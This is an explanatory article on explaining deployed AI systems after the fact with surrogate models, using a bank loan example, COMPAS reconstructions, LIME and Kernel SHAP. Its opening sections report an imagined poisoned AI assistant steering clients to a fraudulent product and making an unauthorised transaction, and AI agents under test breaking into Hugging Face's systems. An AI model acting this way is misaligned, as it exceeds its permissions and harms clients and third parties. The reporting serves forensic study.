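# Explaining deployed AI systems after the fact with surrogate and proxy models

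## What does it mean to explain an AI system with a stand-in model?

Post-hoc explanation means accounting for an AI system's decision or action after it happens. Investigators often cannot examine the system itself because its owner keeps it secret, its operator has changed or withdrawn it, or it consists of millions of internal numbers that no person can interpret. They then examine a substitute by fitting a simpler model to the system's past behaviour, studying a related model that is open to inspection, or rerunning the recorded events.

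Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan in March 2025. A scoring model uses forty facts about her to estimate her risk of failing to repay at 0.27. The bank refuses everyone above 0.20, so it refuses her. A year later she asks why. By then the bank has bought a new scoring model from another supplier and has no working copy of the old one. It still has her application, her score and a table of 60,000 other applications with the old model's decisions. The bank can fit a small, readable model to those 60,000 decisions, check how well it reproduces them, and use it to offer an explanation of her refusal. Running her application through the new model would only show how the new model treats it.

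### Who asks, and what they can see

The applicant wants to know what she could change, or whether she has grounds to contest the refusal. In some places, the law requires the bank to answer her. The bank wants to know whether the same fault affected other customers. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the model treated one group worse than another, and a court needs an account that holds up when the other side's expert challenges it. When an AI system has caused damage, an incident investigator asks what went wrong and where.

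These people rarely have the same evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, follow one imagined incident through three investigations. A financial advice firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The company that made the model has its training data and traces the steering, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in that data. The advice firm has only logs, prompts and records of the assistant's actions. It can show that a suspect document in the assistant's reference store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and it reaches a finding of medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs. It builds an imitation of the assistant and shows that the harmful advice was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the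 cause lay in the model or in the inputs people gave it, and it later learns that the maker has already updated the model. Its conclusion gets low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels by judgement, and they say that nobody has yet tried their procedure on a body of real investigations.

A real inquiry in 2026 ran into similar limits. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, did a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. They reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the inquiry covered seven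 questions agreed beforehand, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that their report notes every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

### The terms

The *target system* is the deployed AI system whose behaviour someone wants explained, in this case the old scoring model. A *proxy* is anything an investigator examines in its place. A *surrogate model* is a proxy fitted to imitate the target system's outputs, and it is usually simple enough for a person to read. According to *Annexe 3*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a surrogate is often a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or a list of rules. A sister model from the old supplier would be a proxy for the bank's lost model but not a surrogate, because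 nobody fitted it to the lost model's decisions. A *replay*, in which the investigator reruns a recorded case, unchanged or with one element altered, is also a proxy.

A surrogate is trained on the target system's outputs rather than the correct answers. In the code for *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that explains models through decision trees, the user trains the tree on the labels that the opaque model predicted instead of the original labels. The bank's surrogate would likewise learn who got a loan but nothing about who repaid one.

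A *global surrogate* is meant to hold for every case the target system handles, while a *local surrogate* is meant to hold only for cases close to one decision. To build a local surrogate, a *ReasonX* user generates artificial cases around the case in question, has the opaque model classify them and fits a tree to the results. The explanation is valid only for that case. Global surrogates have a different weakness, which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes as smoothing away distinct regimes. Suppose the old scoring model judged self-employed applicants by quite different criteria from everybody else. A small tree fitted to all 60,000 decisions might merge the two sets of criteria into one that applied to nobody. A local surrogate built around one self-employed applicant could capture the criteria applied to her, but it would be useless for explaining a decision about a salaried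 nurse.

Explanations also take different forms. A *feature attribution* divides the credit for an output among the inputs. If the average applicant scored 0.12 and this one scored 0.27, an attribution might assign 0.09 of the difference to her short time in her job, 0.05 to card debt and 0.01 to everything else. A *counterfactual explanation* describes changes to the input that would have changed the output. For example, with two years in the job instead of five months, she would have scored 0.19 and got the loan. The ICO recommends counterfactuals for things people can change, such as the factors in a loan decision, but warns that many different changes may reverse a decision, so the few presented can look arbitrary. An investigator who can still run the target system can compute either kind of explanation directly from it. In the bank's case, both would describe the surrogate, and would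 describe the old model only as far as the surrogate resembles it.

The word "surrogate" comes from engineering. A detailed simulation of the air flowing around a wing can take hours or days, so engineers run it for a limited number of wing shapes, fit a fast model to the results and use that model to explore other shapes. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a statistics textbook on surrogates, begins with the definition "A surrogate is a substitute for the real thing". Engineers use surrogates for speed, so the surrogates need not be readable. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish this sense from the readable proxy of explainable AI, and complain that engineering surrogates often hide how the inputs drive the result. The engineer also has an advantage over the bank, because the engineer can still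 run the simulation if the surrogate gives a strange answer.

### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target system's outputs on a stated set of cases. Write $f$ for the target system and $g$ for the surrogate. The expected mismatch between them is

$$M_D(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\ell\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is one case, such as a loan application, $f(x)$ is the target system's output for that case and $g(x)$ is the surrogate's. The loss $\ell$ measures how far apart the two outputs are and is zero if they agree. $D$ is the distribution of cases, which determines what sorts of application count and how often each turns up. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$ means the average over cases drawn from $D$. The lower the mismatch, the higher the fidelity. Some papers use "fidelity" for the mismatch itself. *ExplainReduce*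 (2025), which presents a method for condensing many local explanations into a few, does this and notes that lower fidelity is then, "somewhat paradoxically", better.

An investigator estimates the average from *held-out cases*, which are used only for testing, not for fitting the surrogate. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. If the surrogate and the old model disagree on 60 of 1,000 held-out applications, the mismatch is 0.06 and the fidelity is 94%. For scores, a common loss is the squared difference.

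A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing $D$. Suppose the bank approved 900 of those 1,000 applicants. A surrogate that approves everybody would have a fidelity of 90% but explain none of the 100 refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes one remedy for such unbalanced outcomes, which is to compute fidelity separately for each outcome. For a local surrogate, $D$ is a neighbourhood of the case being explained. A surrogate also needs tests beyond measuring agreement.

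*Faithfulness* is a different property. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the target system's output. In a report, NIST, the American standards institute, calls a similar property "explanation accuracy" and asks that the explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" (quoted in Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*).

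High fidelity does not guarantee a true explanation. Suppose the old model refused everyone from six postal districts and ignored income, and every applicant in the bank's table from those districts earned less than €24,000 while every other applicant earned more. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse below €24,000" would match all 60,000 decisions, including the held-out cases, but its explanation would be false. If the applicant had found a better-paid job and stayed in her flat, the old model would have refused her again.

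The rule about income and the rule about districts fit the table equally well, so the table cannot decide between them. This problem, in which incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well, is called *non-identifiability*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it affects most attempts to explain neural networks, including those that examine a network's internals. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate and scores it with a formula like the one above, but averages over questions instead of cases. The questions can include what the network would have done if someone had set one of its parts to a different value. If several explanations answer the chosen questions equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. It also notes that, if some candidate answers every question exactly, dropping questions can never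 shrink the set of candidates that do so. It therefore matters which questions an investigator can ask. A single application from a low earner in a seventh district would distinguish the bank's two rules, but the model is no longer available to test.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What the investigator has | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions only | Recorded inputs and outputs | Fitting a surrogate to the cases that happened to occur, with no means of trying a new one |
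| Query access | The ability to submit new inputs to the target system and see its outputs | Changing one entry at a time to see whether the decision changes |
| The model's internals | The learned numbers (weights) and the intermediate values of each computation (activations) | Following the computation that led to an output, and altering parts of it to test an account |
| Full records of training and operation | Training data, code, documentation, versions and logs | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design choice, and rebuilding the conditions of the original decision |

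Real cases don't fit the table neatly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the instructions that the operator gave the model. The usual labels for access aren't entirely consistent either. "Black-box" generally means query access and "white-box" means access to the internals, but "grey-box" varies. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for logs and prompts without any internals. Casper and colleagues call access to training data and documentation "outside-the-box" access.

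*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The refused applicant lacks even that. An investigator with query access may still be querying a different version of the model from the one under investigation, since a provider can update a model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between a model's behaviour and the exact version and settings that produced it.

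Access to a model's internals lets an investigator ask more questions, but researchers disagree about how much it adds to an explanation. Casper and colleagues argue that it helps, because a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out without further assumptions, and because many counterfactual methods that rely on queries alone fail to identify which inputs caused the output. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects results in which methods that read the internals produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Large networks also contain redundant pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour, so several causal explanations can pass the same test.

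Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. Extra queries and a larger auditing network helped more than a deeper view when the task was to estimate how differently each of 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. The deeper view was decisive when the task was to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to the first hidden layer they opened was crucial, but access to further layers was not. These were simulations by researchers who knew the right answers, and none of the tasks was to explain a single past decision. Still, they suggest that a regulator who suspects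 a bank of discrimination may learn a lot from many queries, while one who suspects the bank of doctoring the answers needs access to the model's internals.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators' access to the most advanced AI systems is often limited to queries and depends on the developer's discretion. It also finds that evaluators rarely if ever receive internals, training data or even basic documentation. It lists pre-deployment tests by the American and British governments' AI institutes among the examples of deeper access.

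### Explaining afterwards, or choosing a readable model at the start

The bank could have avoided most of this by using a scorecard with eight lines of points. Anyone with the scorecard and the application could then add up the points a year later and see where the applicant lost them. The explanation would be faithful because the same calculation decided the case. The bank would still have to keep a copy of the scorecard. It would also have to choose the scorecard before deployment and might lose some accuracy, since readable models predict as well as opaque ones on some tasks but worse on others.

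Explaining a system after the fact with a surrogate brings back the conflict between simplicity and accuracy. The ICO calls this conflict seemingly unavoidable, since the surrogate has to be simple enough for people to understand and complex enough to represent what the original does. *Context-Adaptive Inference* writes the aim as minimising the sum of the surrogate's mismatch with the target system and a complexity penalty, which is multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the investigator sets. A high $\lambda$ might produce a two-line rule that gets many cases wrong, while a low $\lambda$ might produce a tree with hundreds of branches that nobody will read.

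If a readable surrogate copies an opaque model almost perfectly, the operator may have been able to deploy a readable model instead, but high fidelity alone does not prove it. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied networks that predict quantities and found that simple surrogates could match a network's outputs closely and still lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases the surrogates predicted worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. The small remainder that a surrogate fails to copy may be the part that made the network worth using. Even a perfect surrogate would copy the old model's mistakes about who repays a loan, so the applicant could not use it to find out whether the bank was right to refuse her.

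## How is a model of a whole system built from its past decisions?

The bank in the loan example still has 60,000 of the old model's decisions, and it wants one readable model, called a global surrogate, that imitates all of them. To build it, the bank has to collect the decisions, choose a readable type of model, fit it to the old model's outputs, and test it on held-out cases.

### From a table of decisions to a readable model

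How the bank collects the decisions limits what the surrogate can learn. Each row needs the inputs as the old model received them when it made the decision. If the bank has since corrected an applicant's income, the surrogate will learn from a figure the old model never used. The bank also has to separate decisions by different versions of the model, or the surrogate will blend two sets of rules. It should keep the scores as well as the decisions. Scores of 0.21 and 0.90 both led to a refusal, and a surrogate fitted only to the decisions cannot learn that one of them was close to approval.

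The bank next chooses a type of model, which means guessing how the old model worked. A decision tree represents conditional rules well, such as one that counts card debt only against applicants under thirty, but it has to approximate a gradual effect, such as risk that falls smoothly with age, with a series of steps. An additive model handles gradual effects better because it gives each input its own curve and adds up their contributions. A person can look at the age curve by itself, but a plain additive model cannot express the rule about card debt.

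Fitting a tree means finding good questions to split the cases. A common method measures how mixed a group is. If a share $p$ of the group got refused, its impurity is

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$$

which is 0 when everyone in the group had the same result and 0.5 when half got refused. Take 100 applications with 50 refusals. Splitting them at one year in the job might give 40 people with short tenure, of whom the old model refused 36, and 60 others, of whom it refused 14. The impurities are 0.18 and 0.36, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.29. The split has removed 0.21 of the original 0.5. The program tries every input and every threshold, keeps the split that removes most, and then does the same inside each new group. In all of this, "refused" means refused by the old model.

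For the test, suppose the bank kept back 1,000 applications and the finished tree matches the old model's decision on 940 of them.

| Held-out applicants | Cases | Matches | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |
| Self-employed | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 950 | 910 | about 96% |

The self-employed make up a twentieth of the cases but a third of the disagreements. On a yes-or-no decision, 60% agreement is not far above a coin toss, and with only 50 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The bank could fit a separate tree for the self-employed if the 60,000 rows contain enough of them. Otherwise it should say that its explanation doesn't cover them. The problem isn't visible in the overall agreement of 94%, so the bank has to choose which groups to check, and it can only check groups recorded in its table.

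### What questions to the target system add

Each split in a decision tree divides the remaining cases, so deeper branches have fewer cases to learn from. After five splits, a branch for young self-employed applicants with card debt might hold eleven people, and a rule fitted to so few mostly reflects chance. An investigator who can query the target system can invent a thousand more such applicants and have the system score them.

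Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an early method, TREPAN, on this idea. TREPAN treats a neural network as an oracle that can classify any case. Before choosing a split, it considers at least 1,000 cases. If there are too few real ones, it generates more that satisfy every condition on the path to that point. It next grows the branch with the highest score, which is the share of cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those that the tree still gets wrong. A branch that receives 30% of cases and gets a fifth of them wrong scores 0.06, so it comes before a branch that receives 5% and gets most of them wrong.

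With a limit of 15 questions per tree, fidelity on held-out cases ranged from 85.7%, for recognising a type of DNA sequence, to 95.9%, for a set of Congressional voting records. The trees also predicted the real answers better than trees trained directly on them. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8% and an ordinary tree 71.0%. Eshbaugh, by contrast, found that simple surrogates can lose a network's accuracy advantage altogether. Whether a readable copy keeps the advantage evidently varies from task to task, so it has to be measured each time.

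TREPAN draws the value of each input separately, so it can generate impossible cases, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The network classifies these cases too, and the tree may use one of its few splits to reproduce the result.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate more realistic cases. Their method describes the training data as a set of overlapping clusters, each with its own typical values. It then draws new cases from these clusters, keeping only values that fit the branch in question. In twelve comparisons, its trees matched the target system more closely than those of a standard tree-growing program, though often by a small margin. They also proved that, as the number of queries per split grows, the tree approaches the one that the same procedure would grow with unlimited queries. The proof does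 not show how closely that final tree matches the target system, and the tree approaches its final form slowly. When they extracted ten trees from one model with 20,000 samples per split, two trees agreed on average on 67% of their questions, compared with 25% for an older method. Anyone who reads a single extracted tree as the system's reasoning is therefore relying on a tree in which a third of the questions might differ on a second run.

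The same work shows what a global surrogate can find. The original model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, and it predicted patients' risk of diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the extracted tree rated people as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician told Bastani and colleagues that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes and suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The records fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no previous visits had a higher risk than those who had visited before. A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it. Ranking inputs by their overall influence would have missed the pattern, because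 none of the diagnoses ranked in the top forty. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest also behaved this way, but the bank could not run this check on a model it no longer has.

Newer tools such as ReasonX still fit a tree to an opaque model's labels. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) work with engineering and social simulations. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, they compare the explanations from different surrogates of one simulator, because equally accurate surrogates can use quite different internal logic.

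### Comparing a score with what happened

A regulator often cannot query a system but does have records of how things turned out. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) train one readable model to imitate a risk score and another, on the same people and inputs, to predict the recorded outcome, and then compare the two. For a loan score, the first model would learn which applicants the score treats as risky, and the second would learn which applicants defaulted.

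Both models have to be of the same kind, since otherwise a difference between them might only reflect the difference in kind. Tan and colleagues use additive models, with extra terms for pairs of inputs where needed, because two additive models can be subtracted curve by curve. Write $h_i^S$ for the contribution of input $i$ in the model of the score and $h_i^O$ for its contribution in the model of the outcome. The quantity of interest is

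$$\Delta_i(x_i) = h_i^S(x_i) - h_i^O(x_i)$$

If $\Delta_i$ is positive for applicants aged 22, the score treats being 22 as riskier than the outcomes suggest. Refitting both models on many splits of the data shows how much of the gap could be noise. The two curves must also be on the same scale to be compared. For one Chicago police score, real risk barely changed below a score of 350 and rose sharply above it, so the investigators first converted the score to a scale on which equal steps meant equal changes in risk.

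They tried the method on four scores:

| Score | What outsiders knew about it | Typical error of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-frisk, New York (risk that a person stopped has a weapon) | The whole formula | 0.00 on a scale of 0 to 5 |
| Chicago police (risk of involvement in a shooting) | Which 8 of the 16 released inputs it used | 17.2 on a scale of 0 to 500 |
| Lending Club (risk of default on a loan) | Neither its inputs nor its form | 2.60 on a scale of 2 to 36 |
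| COMPAS (risk that a defendant reoffends) | No exact formula, and only some of the inputs | 2.01 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

The first two were checks on the method. The stop-and-frisk formula gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The copy recovered those weights and gave every other input a weight of zero. This case was easy because the data held every input and an additive model could express the formula exactly. The Chicago score was a harder case. Its copy gave no weight to the eight inputs, including race and sex, that the police said they had left out, even though some of those inputs helped the outcome model make predictions.

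For the online lender Lending Club, having a mortgage in 2007 or 2008 raised the risk of default much more in the outcomes than in the score. The company may have been slow to update its model during the housing crisis. For COMPAS, a proprietary score used across the American criminal justice system, the two models agreed closely on how the number of earlier offences affected risk, but disagreed on race. The score rated African Americans as riskier and white defendants as less risky than the outcomes warranted. It was also too high for women and too low for 18- and 19-year-olds. Tan and colleagues warn that past discrimination may have distorted the outcomes themselves. They list several possible reasons for each gap, such as too few cases in a group or an input missing from the data, but do not claim to know which applies.

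### Inputs missing from the table

A missing input lowers a surrogate's fidelity and can also make the surrogate attribute that input's effect to another input. Suppose the old loan model added 0.04 to the risk score for each missed payment and ignored age, but the bank's surviving table has no column for missed payments. If applicants under 25 averaged two missed payments and everyone else averaged one, a surrogate fitted to this table will add 0.04 to the score for applicants under 25.

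In general, let the target system compute $\alpha x + \beta z$, where the table records $x$ but not $z$, and let the average of $z$ among people with a given $x$ be $c + \gamma x$. The surrogate that fits best is then

$$g(x) = \beta c + (\alpha + \beta\gamma)\,x$$

The surrogate assigns $x$ a weight of $\alpha + \beta\gamma$ instead of $\alpha$. In the example, $\alpha$ is 0, $\beta$ is 0.04 and $\gamma$ is 1, so the weight is 0.04 instead of 0. More data won't correct this error, and held-out cases won't reveal it, because age and missed payments are related in the same way in all of them.

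Tan and colleagues propose a test for such gaps. If the table lacks an input that the system used and that also helps predict the outcome, both of their models will be wrong about the same people, so their errors should be correlated. For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, which is small but clearly above zero. For the other three scores it was close to zero. The COMPAS copy was also inaccurate, and a random forest did no better than the additive model. Adding 3,000 people to the fitting data cut the copy's typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and fitting it to just 1,000 people raised the error only to 2.1. The inaccuracy therefore seems to be due more to missing inputs than to too few cases.

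The test can miss an input that affects the score but not the outcome. For example, a lender's score might penalise applicants for the browser they used, which is irrelevant to repayment. If the data had no browser column, the model of the score would be less accurate but the model of repayment would not, so their errors would not be correlated. A correlation of zero is therefore weak evidence that no arbitrary or prejudiced input is missing from the data.

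### Rival reconstructions of COMPAS

Nobody outside equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, can check a reconstruction of it against the real formula, and even the list of inputs is disputed. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018 preprint, published in a journal in 2020) describes the score as based on 137 variables from a questionnaire. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different paper, equivant objects that the vast majority of the 137 play no part in predicting risk. The list of components that Rudin and colleagues drew from the company's documentation supports the objection. It has 40 questionnaire items and two ages across two scores, one for any new offence and one for violent ones. Rudin and colleagues could compute only 15 of the 40 items.

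The argument over race began in 2016 with ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a yes-or-no result by adding up weighted inputs. It predicted whether a defendant received a medium or high score instead of a low one, using inputs that included age, sex, race, earlier offences and whether the person reoffended within two years. In the regression as Rudin and colleagues reproduce it, being Black had a weight of 0.477, which raises the odds of a medium or high score by about 60% for defendants who are alike in the other inputs. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

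ProPublica's regression sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), according to the table of its results in Rudin and colleagues' paper. This differs slightly from their objection that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but a similar objection applies because the bands are so broad. In the Broward data, the median age at scoring was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in the middle band, so the regression treats them as equal. If COMPAS gives a 27-year-old a higher score than a 33-year-old, the regression can only attribute the difference to other inputs, one of which is race.

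To find out how age enters the score, they started from the company's documentation, which presents the raw score (the figure behind the final 1 to 10) as a weighted sum. Only current age and age at first arrest can lower it. Someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest was the current one, should therefore have about the lowest score possible at that age. If the documentation is right, the lowest scores plotted against age should form a straight line. They formed a curve. Rudin and colleagues approximated it for the general score with three straight pieces, where $a$ is age in years:

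$$f_{\text{age}}(a) = \begin{cases} -0.056\,a - 0.179 & a \le 33.26 \\ -0.032\,a - 0.963 & 33.26 < a < 50.02 \\ -0.021\,a - 1.541 & a \ge 50.02 \end{cases}$$

On this curve, the six years between 27 and 33 are worth 0.34 points of raw score, all of which ProPublica's middle band ignores.

They then subtracted the curve from everyone's score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Including race hardly improved the predictions. A random forest's typical error was 0.533 points without race and 0.524 with it, and three other kinds of model showed similarly small differences. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

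The method was an improvement on another regression because it was meant to isolate the effect of age without the missing inputs. But it assumes that at most ages, someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every component of the score, including the work, education and drug-use items that Rudin and colleagues could not see. Nobody outside the company can fully check this assumption. The researchers argue that it probably holds, since at many ages several people had exactly the same lowest score and the curve was smooth.

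The comparison with and without race is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a small change in average error can hide a difference that matters to defendants. If half of the defendants were Black and COMPAS gave each of them 0.2 points more than an otherwise identical defendant of another race, leaving race out would raise the forest's typical error by roughly the observed 0.009. For a defendant under 33, a difference of three or four years in age changes the score by the same 0.2 points.

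The additive model of Tan and colleagues also let age follow a curve and still found a gap on race, so allowing for the curve does not settle the matter either. But Tan and colleagues asked whether race relates to the score differently than it relates to the outcomes, whereas Rudin and colleagues asked whether predicting the score requires race. Rudin and colleagues think the additive form was probably right, but they reject the result because a model without the survey answers will attribute their effect to whatever correlates with them. That criticism is hard to dismiss, because every copy fitted COMPAS poorly. Rudin and colleagues also point to work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who searched among all the models that imitate COMPAS well for those that rely on race most and least. When the formula is secret, reporting such a range is more honest than reporting one coefficient.

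The reconstruction turned up individual cases that someone with access could check. Rudin and colleagues found people with long records of serious charges and very low scores for violence, including one with 40 earlier charges and a score of 1. Missing inputs could explain a score that looks too high, because the person may have risk factors that the data don't show. But they cannot easily explain a score that looks too low if, according to the documentation, only the two ages lower a score. Rudin and colleagues suspect errors in the data that officials entered, but they cannot rule out a fault in the documentation, which they had already found unreliable about age. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner denied parole after a miscalculated COMPAS score, later found a data error on his form. He could not get the decision changed, because without the formula he could not show that the error had affected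 his score.

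## How is a single decision explained with a local model?

A decision tree that matches 94% of the old model's decisions may still be wrong about the applicant who asked for an explanation. A local surrogate approximates the model only for cases close to hers. The usual methods require query access to the model. If the bank had tried to explain her refusal in March 2025, while the old model was still running, it could have altered entries in her application and observed how the score of 0.27 changed.

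The two best-known methods that work this way are LIME, from 2016, and Kernel SHAP, from 2017. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 21,000 papers that cited LIME by January 2025. Researchers still use both methods as standard baselines for new ones, as in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026). *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) runs both on language models with 1,000 altered inputs per explanation.

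### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For the loan applicant, it would work in four steps:

1. The program makes, say, 5,000 altered copies of her application. Each copy keeps some of the forty entries and replaces the rest, for instance with values from other applications.
2. The old model scores every copy.
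3. The program gives each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It picks a few entries and fits a linear model to the scores, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation of case $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

As before, $f$ is the target system and $g$ is a surrogate, chosen here from a set $G$ of readable models. The complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ is usually zero for a linear model with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and infinite for any other. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch near $x$:

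$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which entries kept their original values. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D(x,z)$ grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast. Finding the best $K$ entries exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected entries by weighted least squares.

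A local explanation can reveal a fault that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

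The method's inventors acknowledged that no linear model can describe the system's output faithfully if that output is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result along with the explanation.

### Kernel SHAP

Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead worked out which weights would give the explanation certain properties. They started from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a model, it lets the inputs enter one at a time and credits each with the change in output when it enters, averaged over every possible order:

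$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of $M$ inputs, and $S$ is a set of inputs that entered before input $i$. To find $v(S)$, the program keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in $S$, fills in the others from a background set of applications, and averages the system's outputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$.

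These credits add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the background average. They are also consistent, meaning that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's credit does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of dividing the score among the inputs has both properties and also gives no credit to a missing input.

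Forty inputs have about a trillion subsets, so nobody can compute the formula directly for the bank's model. Kernel SHAP estimates the values with LIME's regression, dropping the complexity penalty and using these weights:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

$|z'|$ is the number of inputs that keep their original values. With four inputs, a copy that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two has a weight of 1/8. LIME would instead give a copy less weight the more it alters. The Kernel SHAP weight is infinite when a copy keeps all or none of the inputs, which forces the linear model to match the applicant's score and the background average exactly. The regression returns the exact Shapley values for that background if the program tries every subset, and an estimate if it tries only a sample.

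### Two different rules with the same attribution

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that Shapley values can be identical for systems that call for opposite advice. Its example can be adapted to loans. System A refuses a loan only if income is low and debt is high. System B refuses if either is true. A refusal is coded as 1 and an approval as 0, and the replacement values are an adequate income and a modest debt.

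| Income | Debt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Modest | 0 | 1 |
| Adequate | High | 0 | 1 |
| Adequate | Modest | 0 | 0 |

Take an applicant with both problems. Under system A, if low income enters first, it changes nothing, and high debt then causes the refusal. If debt enters first, income causes the refusal. Under system B, whichever enters first causes the refusal and the other adds nothing. The Shapley value of income is therefore

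$$\phi^{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 0.5, \qquad \phi^{B} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$$

and the same calculation gives 0.5 for debt. Yet an applicant who paid off her debt would get the loan from system A and a second refusal from system B.

A counterfactual explanation distinguishes the two systems. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define it as a set of inputs that reverses the decision when all of them change, but not when only some of them do. System A has two such sets, income alone and debt alone, while system B has one, income and debt together. According to *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), a Shapley value measures how much an input adds, on average, to the other inputs' power to produce the output. That average is the same whether each problem is necessary but not sufficient for the refusal, as in system A, or sufficient but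 not necessary, as in system B.

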